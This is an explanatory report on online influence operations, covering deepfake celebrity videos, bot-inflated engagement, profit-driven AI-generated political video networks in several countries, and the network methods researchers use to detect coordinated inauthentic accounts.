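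The German videos began with a genuine clip of the celebrity, then cut to stock footage or still pictures while an AI imitation of the celebrity's voice delivered the invented message. With the face off screen, the makers didn't have to match the lips to the words, which is one of the harder parts of a deepfake. Cameo recordings suit this method because the celebrity is already talking warmly to an unseen stranger. They are also easy to reuse. The network used a doctored clip of the actor James Marsters in a campaign against arming Ukraine, then again in one for dividing Germany.

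After journalists exposed the American campaign, the network targeted one of them. Shalev reports that fake clips showed Brandy Zadrozny of the news channel MS NOW appearing to retract her reporting.

### Views

A view count is the weakest evidence of interest on the page, because a view usually means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they chose to watch it. One person can also account for several views. But viewers tend to read 100,000 views as 100,000 people. They may conclude that the video matters, or that someone would have said so by now if it were false.

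On 16 October Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were "deploying an army of bots to inflate view counts" of the celebrity clips and of false posts about Democratic candidates. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes the passage, which also names Robert De Niro and Cher as impersonated stars. Bloomberg also reported scores of other clips that falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and improprieties.

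The best published evidence of what inflated view counts look like comes from the German campaign. Maristany de las Casas photographed one Matryoshka post just after publication, when it had nine views, and again a few minutes later, when it had 114,600. Another post, the only one on an account with two followers, had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. An unknown account can reach a large audience on X, because X shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, but such an audience normally takes time to build and leaves some comments, particularly under an accusation this lurid.

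Mother Jones estimated that one inflated Matryoshka post had a real audience of probably only a few thousand X users, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage. If the German post with 114,600 displayed views had a similar audience, its counter would have overstated it by a factor of perhaps 20 to 50. This is only an order of magnitude, because the estimate is second-hand and concerns a different post, but a gap that large still makes the displayed number useless as a measure of how many voters saw the clip.

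The Talarico video's view count needs the same caution, although nobody has published evidence that bots inflated it.

It also isn't clear that the inflated views led X's ranking system to promote the posts. If they had, real viewers should have followed, bringing some comments and a slower second rise in likes. Maristany de las Casas found little of either. A ranking system can also compare views with other activity, and 100,000 recorded views but no replies would suggest an uninteresting post at best.

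### Asking fact-checkers to look

The inflated numbers make more sense if the main audience was newsrooms and fact-checkers rather than ordinary voters. Since the Matryoshka network appeared in 2023, it has emailed both groups asking them to verify its own fakes. On X, it posts a one-sentence false claim with the video attached and tags many media organisations, 16 in one example. The requests appear to come from worried members of the public. At first the aim seemed to be to waste fact-checkers' time, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue now thinks the network's operators also want headlines that exaggerate its influence.

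Fact-checkers lose time investigating the network's posts. The German broadcaster DW attributed more than 180 fake posts to it before the German state elections of September 2026. One accused a Left Party candidate in Saxony-Anhalt of murder, so DW asked the police, who confirmed that he was not under investigation. DW also asked a university about invented claims of sex parties and a grading scandal. The operators can make up a new accusation much faster than fact-checkers can get an answer from a press office.

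The network's choice of language also suggests that it is targeting journalists. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 269 posts about the German elections, and only seven were in German, although most of the outlets they imitated were German. German voters have little reason to read a fake German news report in English, but international fact-checkers can read it easily. Nazari and Smirnova found at least six Matryoshka videos from a single day before Sweden's election (*Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*). One imitated the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, and the others used foreign brands, including AFP, Euronews and DW.

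Fact-checkers reasonably start with the claims that have spread furthest, so a post with 114,000 views seems to deserve a public correction, even if the same post would be better left alone with nine. Inflating the count can turn an unseen video into a news story, which may reach far more people than the video did. The count may also be meant to impress whoever pays for the operation. Maristany de las Casas warns that press attention helps the network show its funders that it still matters, and a screenshot of a high view count would serve the same purpose. This is inferred from the pattern, and no internal document from the network has confirmed it.

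The German posts appeared from Monday to Friday between 9 am and 9 pm, mostly in the afternoon and early evening. Alethea's AI-written accounts also posted only on weekdays. In both cases, the automation seems to have depended on people who started it during working hours. The American campaign was a slight exception because it was active on 12 September, a Saturday.

### Likes and reposts

Liking a post is a deliberate action, so viewers can fairly take it as approval, and a ranking system may infer that similar users would enjoy the post too. This gives people a reason to fake likes. A study of apps by Pote and colleagues cites earlier work that found coordinated accounts repeatedly liking and unliking the same posts to manipulate ranking.

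Fake likes often arrive in an unnatural pattern. When Maristany de las Casas tracked one Matryoshka post, all of its likes came in a single spike within an hour of publication. A post that people discover for themselves collects likes unevenly, as it spreads between groups of friends and as people in different time zones wake up. Likes without any other reaction are also suspicious. Before the 2024 US election, DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) identified a post with a video about election fraud that had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. A genuine post can look like that, but an inflammatory political claim with that many likes would usually draw at least one reply or repost.

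A repost suggests that someone was willing to put their name to a video, and it shows the video to their followers. Other election fraud posts in the DFRLab investigation had more than 100 reposts, nearly all from one bot network. The accounts that had reposted one of these posts also routinely reposted cryptocurrency promotions. The network looks like a service with several customers, though it could also be a political network using commercial spam as cover. The reposts did little to spread the videos. None had reached 7,000 views, probably because few real people follow accounts that routinely repost cryptocurrency promotions.

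### Replies and comments

Replies and comments give a reader more information than an engagement count does, because they show what other people apparently think and why. A reader who is unsure about a video often scrolls down to see whether anybody has debunked it. Twenty comments from supposed locals who "saw it happen" can answer that doubt, and a similar number of insults can make a politician look hated, though such comments may or may not change anybody's mind. A ranking system that treats replies as a sign of lively conversation may also promote the post, even when the replies are hostile.

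Operators send replies in bulk to chosen people. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote, Elmas and colleagues, 2025) was the first large quantitative study of the tactic, based on Twitter's archives of 43 state-sponsored operations. The accounts in those archives had sent 17.9 million replies to 15.3 million tweets by outsiders, so most of those tweets got only one. The researchers counted a tweet as the target of an attack if it got at least five direct replies from an operation's accounts. That left 96,041 tweets by 15,016 people and organisations. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but changing it barely affected how well they could detect the attacks.

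The median targeted tweet got eight coordinated replies, though 54 tweets got more than 1,000 each. Eight replies would be hard to notice under a president's post, but they might be most of the conversation under a local reporter's. The median delay before a coordinated reply was three hours. The median target had 22,540 followers, and most targets were attacked over only one tweet, so the operators seem to have chosen particular posts rather than pursued the same people every day.

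Pote and colleagues looked up the targets of two campaigns by hand. The Serbian campaign had 1,175 targets, more than half of them in Serbia. Among those whose profession they could establish, journalists (102) and state officials (99) were the largest groups. Earlier research had found that the campaign's accounts left supportive messages for President Aleksandar Vučić and flooded opposition politicians' posts with negative ones to make the opposition look unpopular. The campaign linked to Egypt had 372 targets, with more in Saudi Arabia (74) than in Egypt (39). The largest groups were news organisations (67) and journalists (52).

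Pote and colleagues then trained two classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. The first predicts whether a tweet is under attack. They trained it on 3,866 targeted tweets and an equal number that the same people posted after the operation's last reply to them, so it could not succeed merely by identifying the kind of person who gets attacked. It reached an AUC of 0.88. The second predicts whether an account that replied to a targeted tweet was part of the attack, and it reached an AUC of 0.97. Both are random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, and both use behaviour and network features rather than the politics of any one campaign.

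Even with an AUC of 0.97, the account classifier could flag more genuine users than fake ones, because fake accounts were rare among the people replying. The data contained 7,670 accounts from the operations and 874,248 others. Suppose a platform set the classifier to catch 90% of the fake accounts, and this setting also wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. It would catch about 6,900 fakes and flag about 43,700 genuine users, so roughly six in seven of the flagged accounts would be genuine. The real error rates depend on the setting, and some of the "genuine" accounts may belong to operations that Twitter never found. Even so, the classifier is better suited to finding accounts for investigators to examine than to suspending people automatically. The tweet classifier may be more useful for this, because a journalist whose posts it repeatedly flags can lead investigators to an unreported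 operation.

### The estimate for Georgia

Before the November 2026 election for governor of Georgia, Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, examined the discussion on X. In periods that included the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies came from accounts it classed as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and joining the same conversations. Cyabra's chief marketing officer, David Low, said the accounts look for inflammatory conversations among real people and amplify them.

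The figure is a peak, and it describes replies in the conversations that Cyabra studied, not all political posts about Georgia, let alone Georgian voters. A small number of busy accounts can produce many replies, so the share of replies that are fake can differ from the share of accounts that are fake. Cyabra's *How Nigeria-Based Operators Infiltrated Authentic US Conversations* reports that 25% of the accounts in a discussion of US-Nigerian relations, or 2,627 profiles, were fake. A headline about "bots" could easily confuse a quarter of accounts with a quarter of replies.

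The two signs of coordination that WSB-TV describes are sensible, but they apply to hundreds of accounts, and the broadcaster gives no error rate for the larger group that Cyabra called inauthentic. If the company's method wrongly flagged one genuine reply in ten and caught every fake one, a reported share of 25% would correspond to a true share of about 17%. If it missed many of the fakes, the true share could be higher than 25%. Timing is also hard to use as evidence during debate week, because thousands of real people watch the same broadcast and react to the same remark within seconds.

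The accounts attacked both candidates. Cyabra did not establish why, who ran them, or whether they were in the United States. Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, told WSB-TV that the people behind such an operation may simply want division, and that AI can now send messages "for pennies". Two rival operations would produce the same mixture of attacks, as would a commercial network that replies to whatever is popular.

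## Political video networks run for money

A channel owner can earn money from political videos without a political client paying for them. YouTube gives eligible channels a share of the income from advertisements on their videos, and Meta pays approved creators according to views, plays and engagement. On both platforms, a bigger audience means more money, whichever side the video favours. Under Meta's rules, inflammatory posts about immigration may earn less, but the company appeared to enforce this poorly, according to ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025).

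Nobody can reliably predict which video will become popular, so an operator has good reason to make many cheap ones. A language model writes the script, and a presenter costs little. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, an investigation for the news site Semafor, Tani (2026) found a recruitment notice that offered $26 a video. At an assumed rate of $2 per thousand views (real rates vary widely), a channel recovers that fee after 13,000 views. One video in Tani's investigation had 474,000 views, which at that rate would bring in about $950. That would pay presenters for 36 more videos, so the operator could afford for most of them to fail.

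The non-profit group Reset Tech studied more than 150 anonymous channels attacking Britain's Labour Party (The Guardian, 2025). The channels produced over 56,000 videos and drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. That averages roughly 21,000 views a video, though a few hits probably account for much of the total.

Operators promote whichever politics attract viewers. In 2016, teenagers in Macedonia made hundreds of pro-Trump accounts because pro-Clinton ones drew less engagement, according to the communication scholar Yotam Ophir in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026).

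### Invented news from Ukraine

On 2 January 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine, but no such attack had happened. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab connected the channel to 25 others in its March 2026 study *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*. The channels published in English and Russian and mixed summaries of real news with invented events. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels showed AI-generated newsreaders sitting behind desks.

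Some videos on a channel called Word Power 360 still carried the branding of another, Top Stories Now. This suggests that the channels shared material, although Word Power 360 could also have stolen the videos. Theft doesn't explain why eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later restarted together. Several channels also switched in parallel from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, which DFRLab thinks was a way to test which conflict drew the most viewers. This is weaker evidence of coordination, because unrelated news channels also change topics in response to events.

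The headline figure of nearly two billion views includes views of whatever some of the accounts showed before the AI videos began in the summer of 2025. Some accounts are much older than those videos, and the oldest dates from 2007. The 26 channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them on a single channel.

DFRLab did not identify the operators. It saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels received any of the ad revenue, so profit is a likely but unconfirmed motive. Some channels disappeared during the research while similar ones appeared, and 23 of the 26 were still active on 23 March 2026.

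### Canada's fake commentators

The Canadian channels give better evidence of motive, because reporters eventually reached some of the people behind them. In July 2025, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* described 42 AI-generated channels posing as Canadian news sources after that April's federal election. Within a few days of one another, three of them published videos titled "Mark Carney Tears Up As Governor General Makes Shocking Ruling On Election ...", using the same script with a few words changed. Nobody seems to have checked the scripts, since 17 videos raised suspicions about voting in Vancouver South, an electoral district that no longer existed under that name. DFRLab did not name the owners, but noted that channel owners believe Western audiences bring in more advertising money. YouTube suspended most of the channels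 during the investigation, after the videos had passed five million views.

On 15 July YouTube tightened its rule against earning money from mass-produced and repetitive videos. The Canadian Press (2025) found that human presenters began to appear on similar channels in August. One presenter, "reporter Andrew Wilson", was a voiceover artist from Pennsylvania. The timing suggests that the owners were avoiding the new rule, but they may also have wanted to please viewers, one of whom commented, "Nice to see your face — feels less clickbaity." The practice also predates the rule change, as DFRLab's *Inauthentic YouTube channels spam partisan content from fringe sites* had already described hired voice actors reading out partisan articles.

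YouTube terminated four of the channels, though one with 60,000 subscribers was back before the end of October. Zone Media, which owned another, denied using AI or automation and called itself "a legitimate media network team".

By April 2026, the networks were covering Alberta's possible secession from Canada. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 channels with nearly 40 million views between them. The channels shared more than 25,000 segments of news footage, and four human presenters introduced themselves in almost the same words. The researchers transcribed 4,474 videos and used a language model to classify them minute by minute. In videos that mentioned Alberta, about 7% of the classified segments favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on genuine separatist channels. Ross and colleagues flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation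 and considered political influence a plausible aim, but found the evidence on origin and intent inconclusive.

Within weeks the Canadian broadcaster CBC had traced at least three such channels to the Netherlands. Its reporter Eric Szeto told Buffalo Toronto Public Media that a voice actor in Calgary had recorded a script about separatism as an audition, heard nothing back, and later found his recording on YouTube. The actor still had scripts and contact details from the Dutch people who had approached him. Szeto's team concluded that the channels' owners wanted money and found no sign of a government campaign.

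The channel owners have given conflicting accounts of their involvement. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that one of three Dutch nationals admitted involvement to the broadcaster BNR and the other two denied it. Szeto says at least one owner admitted involvement to CBC and then took it back. The three have links to Faceless Education, a business that teaches people to run anonymous YouTube channels. The business denied wanting to influence politics. YouTube closed 30 channels.

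The three channels show that enthusiasm for annexation need not come from a foreign government, though they don't establish who ran the rest. Most of the few commenters who mentioned where they lived named places in the United States, and American viewers may simply have preferred the story in which Alberta joins their country.

### Hired presenters in the United States

In January 2026 Donald Trump shared two clips from a YouTube account that falsely said Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. In August, *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) described many such accounts. One, New York Reports, got nearly 300,000 views by claiming that Wells Fargo was leaving California, based on a bank branch closing in Iowa and a new office in Florida. The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says it worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts,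 which the company then removed. YouTube also removed New York Reports and other accounts that Semafor had pointed out, citing its rules against spam.

Two researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, had noticed that about a dozen channels were using similar scripts but had real people reading them, which the August article missed. "William", a middle-aged man at a kitchen table, was an actor who had also advertised a meat thermometer. The network had collected 45 million views and 90,000 comments.

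Several clues connected the channels. Ten used the same music, and seven included the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that Riddance compared 622 transcripts and found 304 script segments shared by the American channels of "Omar" and "Julian". Julian once called himself Omar. There was stronger evidence from the business behind the channels. When Tani asked the actor playing William who the broker was, he answered "Casgains", and an internal Casgains dashboard that anyone could find through Google listed several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem". Casgains belongs to Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate who also co-founded Virelox, a company that makes online videos popular for clients.

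Chan told Tani that Virelox was "an independent digital media publisher" with more than 50 staff. He said it took no money from campaigns or other political sponsors, used no synthetic newsreaders and had no connection to New York Reports. The performer behind Omar said the channels were his own and expressed his views, which he described as libertarian socialist.

YouTube then terminated 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that the article had named. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026), Chan confirmed the details of the reporting but called it a "hit piece", and now spoke of exposing "hypocritical socialists like Mamdani", the mayor of New York. He may have been sincere, but one of the linked channels, Felmon's Talk Show, had attacked Trump until its videos lost momentum, and its host, an actor, soon reappeared on New York Reports attacking Democrats.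 The actor could have found the second job himself, so the switch doesn't refute Chan's denial about New York Reports, but it suggests that his network would produce whichever political outrage made money.

### Videos of a collapsing Britain

*Scams, Lies and AI* (2026), a BBC Panorama programme, looked at AI-generated videos of a Britain that immigration had supposedly ruined. Some showed cities in decay or Sharia law in Parliament. One of the main Facebook pages, Great British People, claimed to be in Yorkshire, but somebody in Sri Lanka ran it, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026). The page's video of an elderly man crying over his pension got more than 1.3 million views, the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026) reported.

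The BBC found dozens of interconnected Facebook and Instagram accounts run from Sri Lanka, the United States, Vietnam, the Maldives and elsewhere. Meta's transparency tools listed the accounts managing another page, Britain Today, as located in Sri Lanka. Some creators told the BBC that they mainly wanted engagement and advertising income. Neither newspaper explains how the BBC linked the accounts or reports what Meta did about them.

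ISD had published fuller evidence the previous November about a Sri Lankan network of 128 Facebook pages and groups with a combined audience of 1.6 million. The pages had the same advertising text and the same mistakes, such as "fallow" for "follow". The man who appeared to run the network sold a course on making money from Facebook, and his training videos showed some of its pages. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes him telling the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants". A few of the pages also carried posts in favour of immigration, which is hard to explain if he was campaigning against it.

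The most detailed account from an operator is in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), in which a man in Pakistan says he earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page. The page had the same name as the one the BBC found, Britain Today, but may not be the same page. It had 192,000 followers and posted memes calling for the deportation of all Muslims. "We have no interest in news," he said, adding that his English was too poor to understand the videos. The reporters doubted that he could have missed what the pictures showed. He deleted many of the posts, and Meta removed the page and its Instagram account.

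### Is it astroturfing?

The kitchen-table presenters fit the definition. Viewers may take William for an angry private citizen, but he is hired to read a script, and when Omar and Julian agree with him, one company looks like three independent people. The synthetic newsreaders that DFRLab documented fit less well because they imitate news organisations rather than the public.

These networks mainly fake the speakers, and their viewers are often real, unlike the audiences that bot networks create to inflate view counts. The dashboard showed that the audience for one of Chan's personas was 85% American and 80% over 55. Riddance found that the commenters overlapped with those on other right-leaning channels and thought most were genuine, though it could not rule out a very sophisticated set of fakes.

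Some networks may fake both. Ross and colleagues examined the 1% of commenters on several Alberta channels whose activity looked most coordinated. These accounts appeared on up to 13 of the 20 channels and responded within minutes of a new video. They appeared together about a hundred times as often as equally active accounts chosen at random, though a higher figure was expected because they had been selected for coordination. Devoted fans might produce some of this pattern, but so would bought comments. Chan boasted on X that his accounts could make YouTube treat a subject as breaking news by posting about it together, summing this up as "manufacturing news > reporting news". Nobody has confirmed that this worked, but if it did, it was astroturfing aimed at YouTube's ranking system.

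Whether the networks count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) depends on the definition. If CIB means accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them, Chan's channels qualify whatever his motive, but a single page run by one man in Pakistan does not, however ugly its posts. Platforms have tended to treat profit separately. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, wrote that most inauthentic activity on Facebook was spam "typically motivated by money, not politics". Facebook later defined influence operations as efforts to manipulate public debate "for a strategic goal", which would exclude someone who only wants advertising income. Meta's current CIB rule has no such condition, but it requires "particularly sophisticated" deception, and a network that misspells "follow" might not meet that standard.

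YouTube called the American channels spam, so it did not have to decide what Chan believed. This is sensible, because motive is hard to establish from outside. The best sign of a commercial operation is indifference to which side benefits. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that reused the same invented stories for politicians from opposing parties. A drawback of treating the channels as spam is that viewers never learn who was talking to them. Removal does not necessarily end the business either. Chan wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January, months before the network reached its 45 million views.

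A commercial network can also take on a political client without changing its methods. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political groups already hire firms that pay little-known creators to post hundreds of nearly identical videos. One woman posted dozens of clips promoting Tom Steyer in California's primary. A few weeks later, she appeared on a different account, complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan".

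## How coordinated accounts are detected

Riddance AI connected Caleb Chan's YouTube presenters partly by comparing transcripts and finding passages that supposedly independent hosts shared. Researchers apply the same idea to hundreds of thousands of accounts at a time. They record what each account did, measure how similar each pair's actions are, and link the most similar accounts in a co-action network.

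Investigators can detect coordination by comparing when accounts post the same clips, even if no single account looks automated. A paid writer, for example, can run an account that looks human. If forty accounts repeatedly post the same clips within a minute of one another, the pattern needs an explanation, even though the timing of any one post would not be evidence of coordination.

Keller and colleagues devised an early version of the method, and Schoch and colleagues (2022) applied it to astroturfing campaigns on several continents in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. The campaigns left remarkably similar patterns in different political settings, which Schoch and colleagues attribute to the workers' incentives. Members of a genuine movement care about its cause, but someone paid to run ten accounts has little reason to give each one its own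 personality, and clients can rarely afford to check. Some coordination is also unavoidable because the accounts have to spread a common message. Pacheco and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach so that any unexpectedly similar behaviour, from shared content to nearly simultaneous posts, could link two accounts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) explain in *TeleTwin*.

### From actions to a network

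The researcher first chooses which traces to compare. A trace is a recorded action that two accounts might share, such as posting a particular clip, speaking a particular sentence or uploading within a particular five minutes. She then builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each trace. In this small example, the traces are comments on five videos, and a 1 means the account commented on that video.

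| Account | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Video 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measure of how well two rows match is cosine similarity. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the entries for accounts A and B under video i, then

similarity(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The top part of the fraction measures what the accounts share. The bottom part corrects for how active each one is, since an account that comments on everything would otherwise look similar to every other account. The result is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that divide their activity in exactly the same way.

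A and B share three videos, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (√3 × √4), or 0.87. B and C share only video 4, which gives 1 ÷ (√4 × √2), or 0.35. A and C share no videos and score 0. If the researcher keeps only links of 0.8 or more, the network includes A and B but not C. At a threshold of 0.3, C would join through its link to B, so the size of the network depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

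Popular videos can make unrelated accounts look coordinated at this step. Suppose two strangers, D and E, each leave four comments while arguing under a viral clip, and one comment on an obscure video that the other has never seen. If the table records the number of comments, their similarity is 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94. This is higher than the similarity between A and B, even though D and E are not coordinating.

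Researchers therefore give common traces less weight. A standard scheme, TF-IDF, comes from text search, where it stops words such as "the" from making all documents look alike. In one version, the researcher multiplies each entry by ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that left that trace. If 5,000 of 10,000 accounts commented on the viral clip, its weight is ln(2), about 0.7. If two accounts commented on each obscure video, each of those videos has a weight of ln(5,000), about 8.5. The similarity between D and E drops to 0.10 and the link disappears. The similarity between A and B stays at 0.87 as long as their videos were about equally obscure.

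Weighting doesn't help with accounts that did only one thing. Two people whose only recorded action is a comment on the viral clip will score 1 at any weight above zero, because their rows are identical. Many studies therefore also require several shared actions before linking two accounts.

The last steps are to keep the strongest part of the network and look at who is in it. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2026), Luceri, Salkar and colleagues usually kept the 2% of accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when an account has strong links to other high-scoring accounts. For links based on posting times, which match by accident more often, they first discarded all but the strongest 0.5% of links and then kept the top 5% of accounts. Even strict percentile cut-offs like these will always select some accounts, including when every user is honest.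 A person still has to open the profiles and decide whether the match means anything, and in this study two annotators did so independently.

### What video adds

Videos are harder to match than web links because two uploads of the same speech can differ in cropping, captions, music and length, and TikTok encourages people to remix one another's posts. *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) identifies which features survive each kind of reuse. Downloading a clip and uploading it again preserves the sound and picture, but TikTok gives the new post a different music identifier and the description may change. A Duet shows the original beside the new video on a split screen, so the sound survives along with part of the picture. A Stitch plays the original and then the new user's contribution, so a transcript of the original matches only the beginning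 of the new post. Sound is the most reliable feature to compare, but no single comparison catches every kind of reuse.

Researchers compare speech by first transcribing it with software. They can then count the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, or convert each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The cosine formula works on embeddings as it does on rows of comments.

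To compare the images in videos, Wohlert and colleagues took a frame every three seconds and reduced it to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the image changes slightly. This method matched different cuts of the same interview, but it could fail when the picture was zoomed in. It also matched unrelated videos that contained long stretches of black screen.

Investigators can also compare artificial voices. Software can turn each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly each pitch sounds at each moment, and group the recordings that seem to use the same synthetic voice. A shared voice is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because thousands of unconnected people may pick the same popular voice, just as they may share the same viral clip.

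### The US election on TikTok

Luceri and colleagues examined about 1.35 million TikTok videos that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024 with hashtags or keywords about the US presidential election. They anonymised the candidates as "CandidateX" and "CandidateY" and ran the analysis separately for each trace and month.

The order of hashtags helped reveal coordinated accounts. Many people label a video #election2024, but few independently choose the same five hashtags in the same order. In August, comparing hashtag sequences isolated 68 accounts, each linked to all the others with a similarity of 1. Their usernames began with CandidateX's name, they posted in succession less than five minutes apart, and their videos carried an identical "Team CandidateX" watermark. One hashtag sequence appeared in 624 video descriptions.

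More than a third of the group's videos had synthetic voices, of nine kinds. Luceri and colleagues suspect the operators varied the voices to avoid detection. The operators may also have been several people who each used whatever voice software they had.

A separate group of 68 accounts surfaced in September. They posted political footage, often from debates, on the left of the screen and unrelated material, such as chocolate-making, on the right. The result looks like a TikTok Duet, but the makers assembled it themselves. Covering half the picture may hide a duplicate from software, but it may also just keep people watching. Twenty-one of the accounts had names made of "user" and a long number, though TikTok assigns such names to people who never choose one.

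Shared web addresses revealed accounts that used no hashtags, which the hashtag test would have missed. There were 16 of these accounts in August and 33 in September. Their links led to a page that promoted a film associated with CandidateY and prompted visitors to enter their names and email addresses.

Posting times revealed various kinds of coordination, some of it hardly political. In August, one group sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and another copied stock-market videos. In September, a group asked for donations for families in Gaza, usually through different PayPal links. Its videos opened with an unrelated funny or satisfying clip, and their descriptions included election keywords, presumably to reach people following the campaign.

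Luceri and colleagues used speech in the videos to identify 102 accounts supporting CandidateY in August and 42 accounts built around CandidateX in September. The September videos showed the candidate for a few seconds, then landscapes or other stock scenes, while a voice resembling the candidate's gave motivational advice. They compared 426 of these recordings with 3,268 verified ones, and the two sets separated clearly. Differences in recording quality or background music could explain some of that difference, but two annotators who listened to the clips agreed on 421 of them and judged most to be fake.

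The rule for matching speech linked two accounts only if they posted transcripts with a similarity of exactly 1, in the same second, at least twice. An earlier version of the study, by Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), covered 793,000 videos from August and September and reported that transcript similarity did not work. The later paper found its clusters in those same two months, so its stricter rule probably explains the different result. A similar rule for repeated footage identified 67 CandidateY accounts that posted almost exclusively between 6 pm and 8 pm UTC.

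Four of the traces (links, timing, speech and footage) led to accounts promoting CandidateY, but the four sets of accounts barely overlapped. An investigator who checked only the links would have found a few dozen accounts and missed most of the campaign.

Duets and Stitches produced no suspicious groups. People use them to react to well-known videos, so one user may Duet a candidate's speech to praise it and another to mock it. Video replies to comments revealed a cluster of very active partisans who argued with their opponents, but they didn't follow a shared schedule or repeat a shared message. Written comments were similar mainly because commenters were discussing the same trending videos. Operators may also avoid Duets because each one openly points to another video, although the study can't show this. Luceri and colleagues caution that other data or better methods might still reveal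 coordination in these features.

### Coordinated, but inauthentic?

The evidence that these accounts were coordinated is very good, but it is less clear that all of them were deceptive. An account named after a candidate, with a "Team" watermark on its videos, makes clear whom it supports. A viewer might wrongly assume that 68 such accounts belong to 68 separate fans. If a handful of people ran them, that would be astroturfing, but nobody has established who ran them. Imitating a candidate's voice is more clearly deceptive.

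TikTok's later account removals offer some outside support. By the time of the study, all 19 accounts in an October group were gone, as were the CandidateY accounts identified through links and repeated footage. Yet Luceri and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts had disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with so many empty clusters. TikTok's reasons for the removals are not public.

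### The German study

Wohlert and colleagues used the main hashtags of German parties to collect 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before the European Parliament election of June 2024. They built a separate network for each of seven kinds of match, including descriptions, music, speech and pictures, then compared the networks. The music network had the most links, but it lacked about 70% of those found by matching speech transcripts.

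Some of the groups looked much like the American ones. One had usernames made of a woman's first name and a number. Its accounts posted talk-show clips with slanted captions. Some added chatty personal videos to seem more authentic, but the same person appeared on several accounts. Other accounts used words such as "aktuell" (current) and "Nachrichten" (news) to pass for news agencies. Most of these accounts posted only around the election.

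The most instructive group, which was probably genuine, used the song "L'amour toujours". The song had become a favourite of the German far right and caused a national scandal that May, when a video showed people in a bar shouting racist lines to it. The accounts shared a message and a soundtrack, but they showed no clear sign of automation and were still active long after the election. Wohlert and colleagues think they belonged to real supporters who bonded over the song. A smaller left-wing group formed around an anti-Nazi track in much the same way. The hashtag network had similar problems, since it linked a party's critics to its admirers and included the open campaign of the small party Volt.

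The German and American studies differ on timing. Luceri and colleagues required accounts to post identical speech in the same second, while Wohlert and colleagues got clearer results by counting how often two accounts matched than by measuring how quickly they did. In Germany, the same material often appeared over a longer period, and a short time window split groups. Common actions also coincide by chance, particularly when half the users in the data share a piece of music with someone else. A same-second rule gives strong evidence against the accounts it catches, but an operator could evade it by waiting a minute between posts.

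The researchers set the German thresholds for their audio and video comparisons using only 20 pairs of videos, which two German speakers had labelled. The audio measure classified every pair correctly, but 20 pairs are too few to show how accurate it would be on thousands.

### Campaigns that never repeat a sentence

Language models can undermine any detection method that depends on repeated words. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures no longer captured campaigns whose messages a model had written. The same problem applies to video. If a model had reworded the script for each of Chan's presenters, the rule that detected repeated speech on TikTok would have found nothing.

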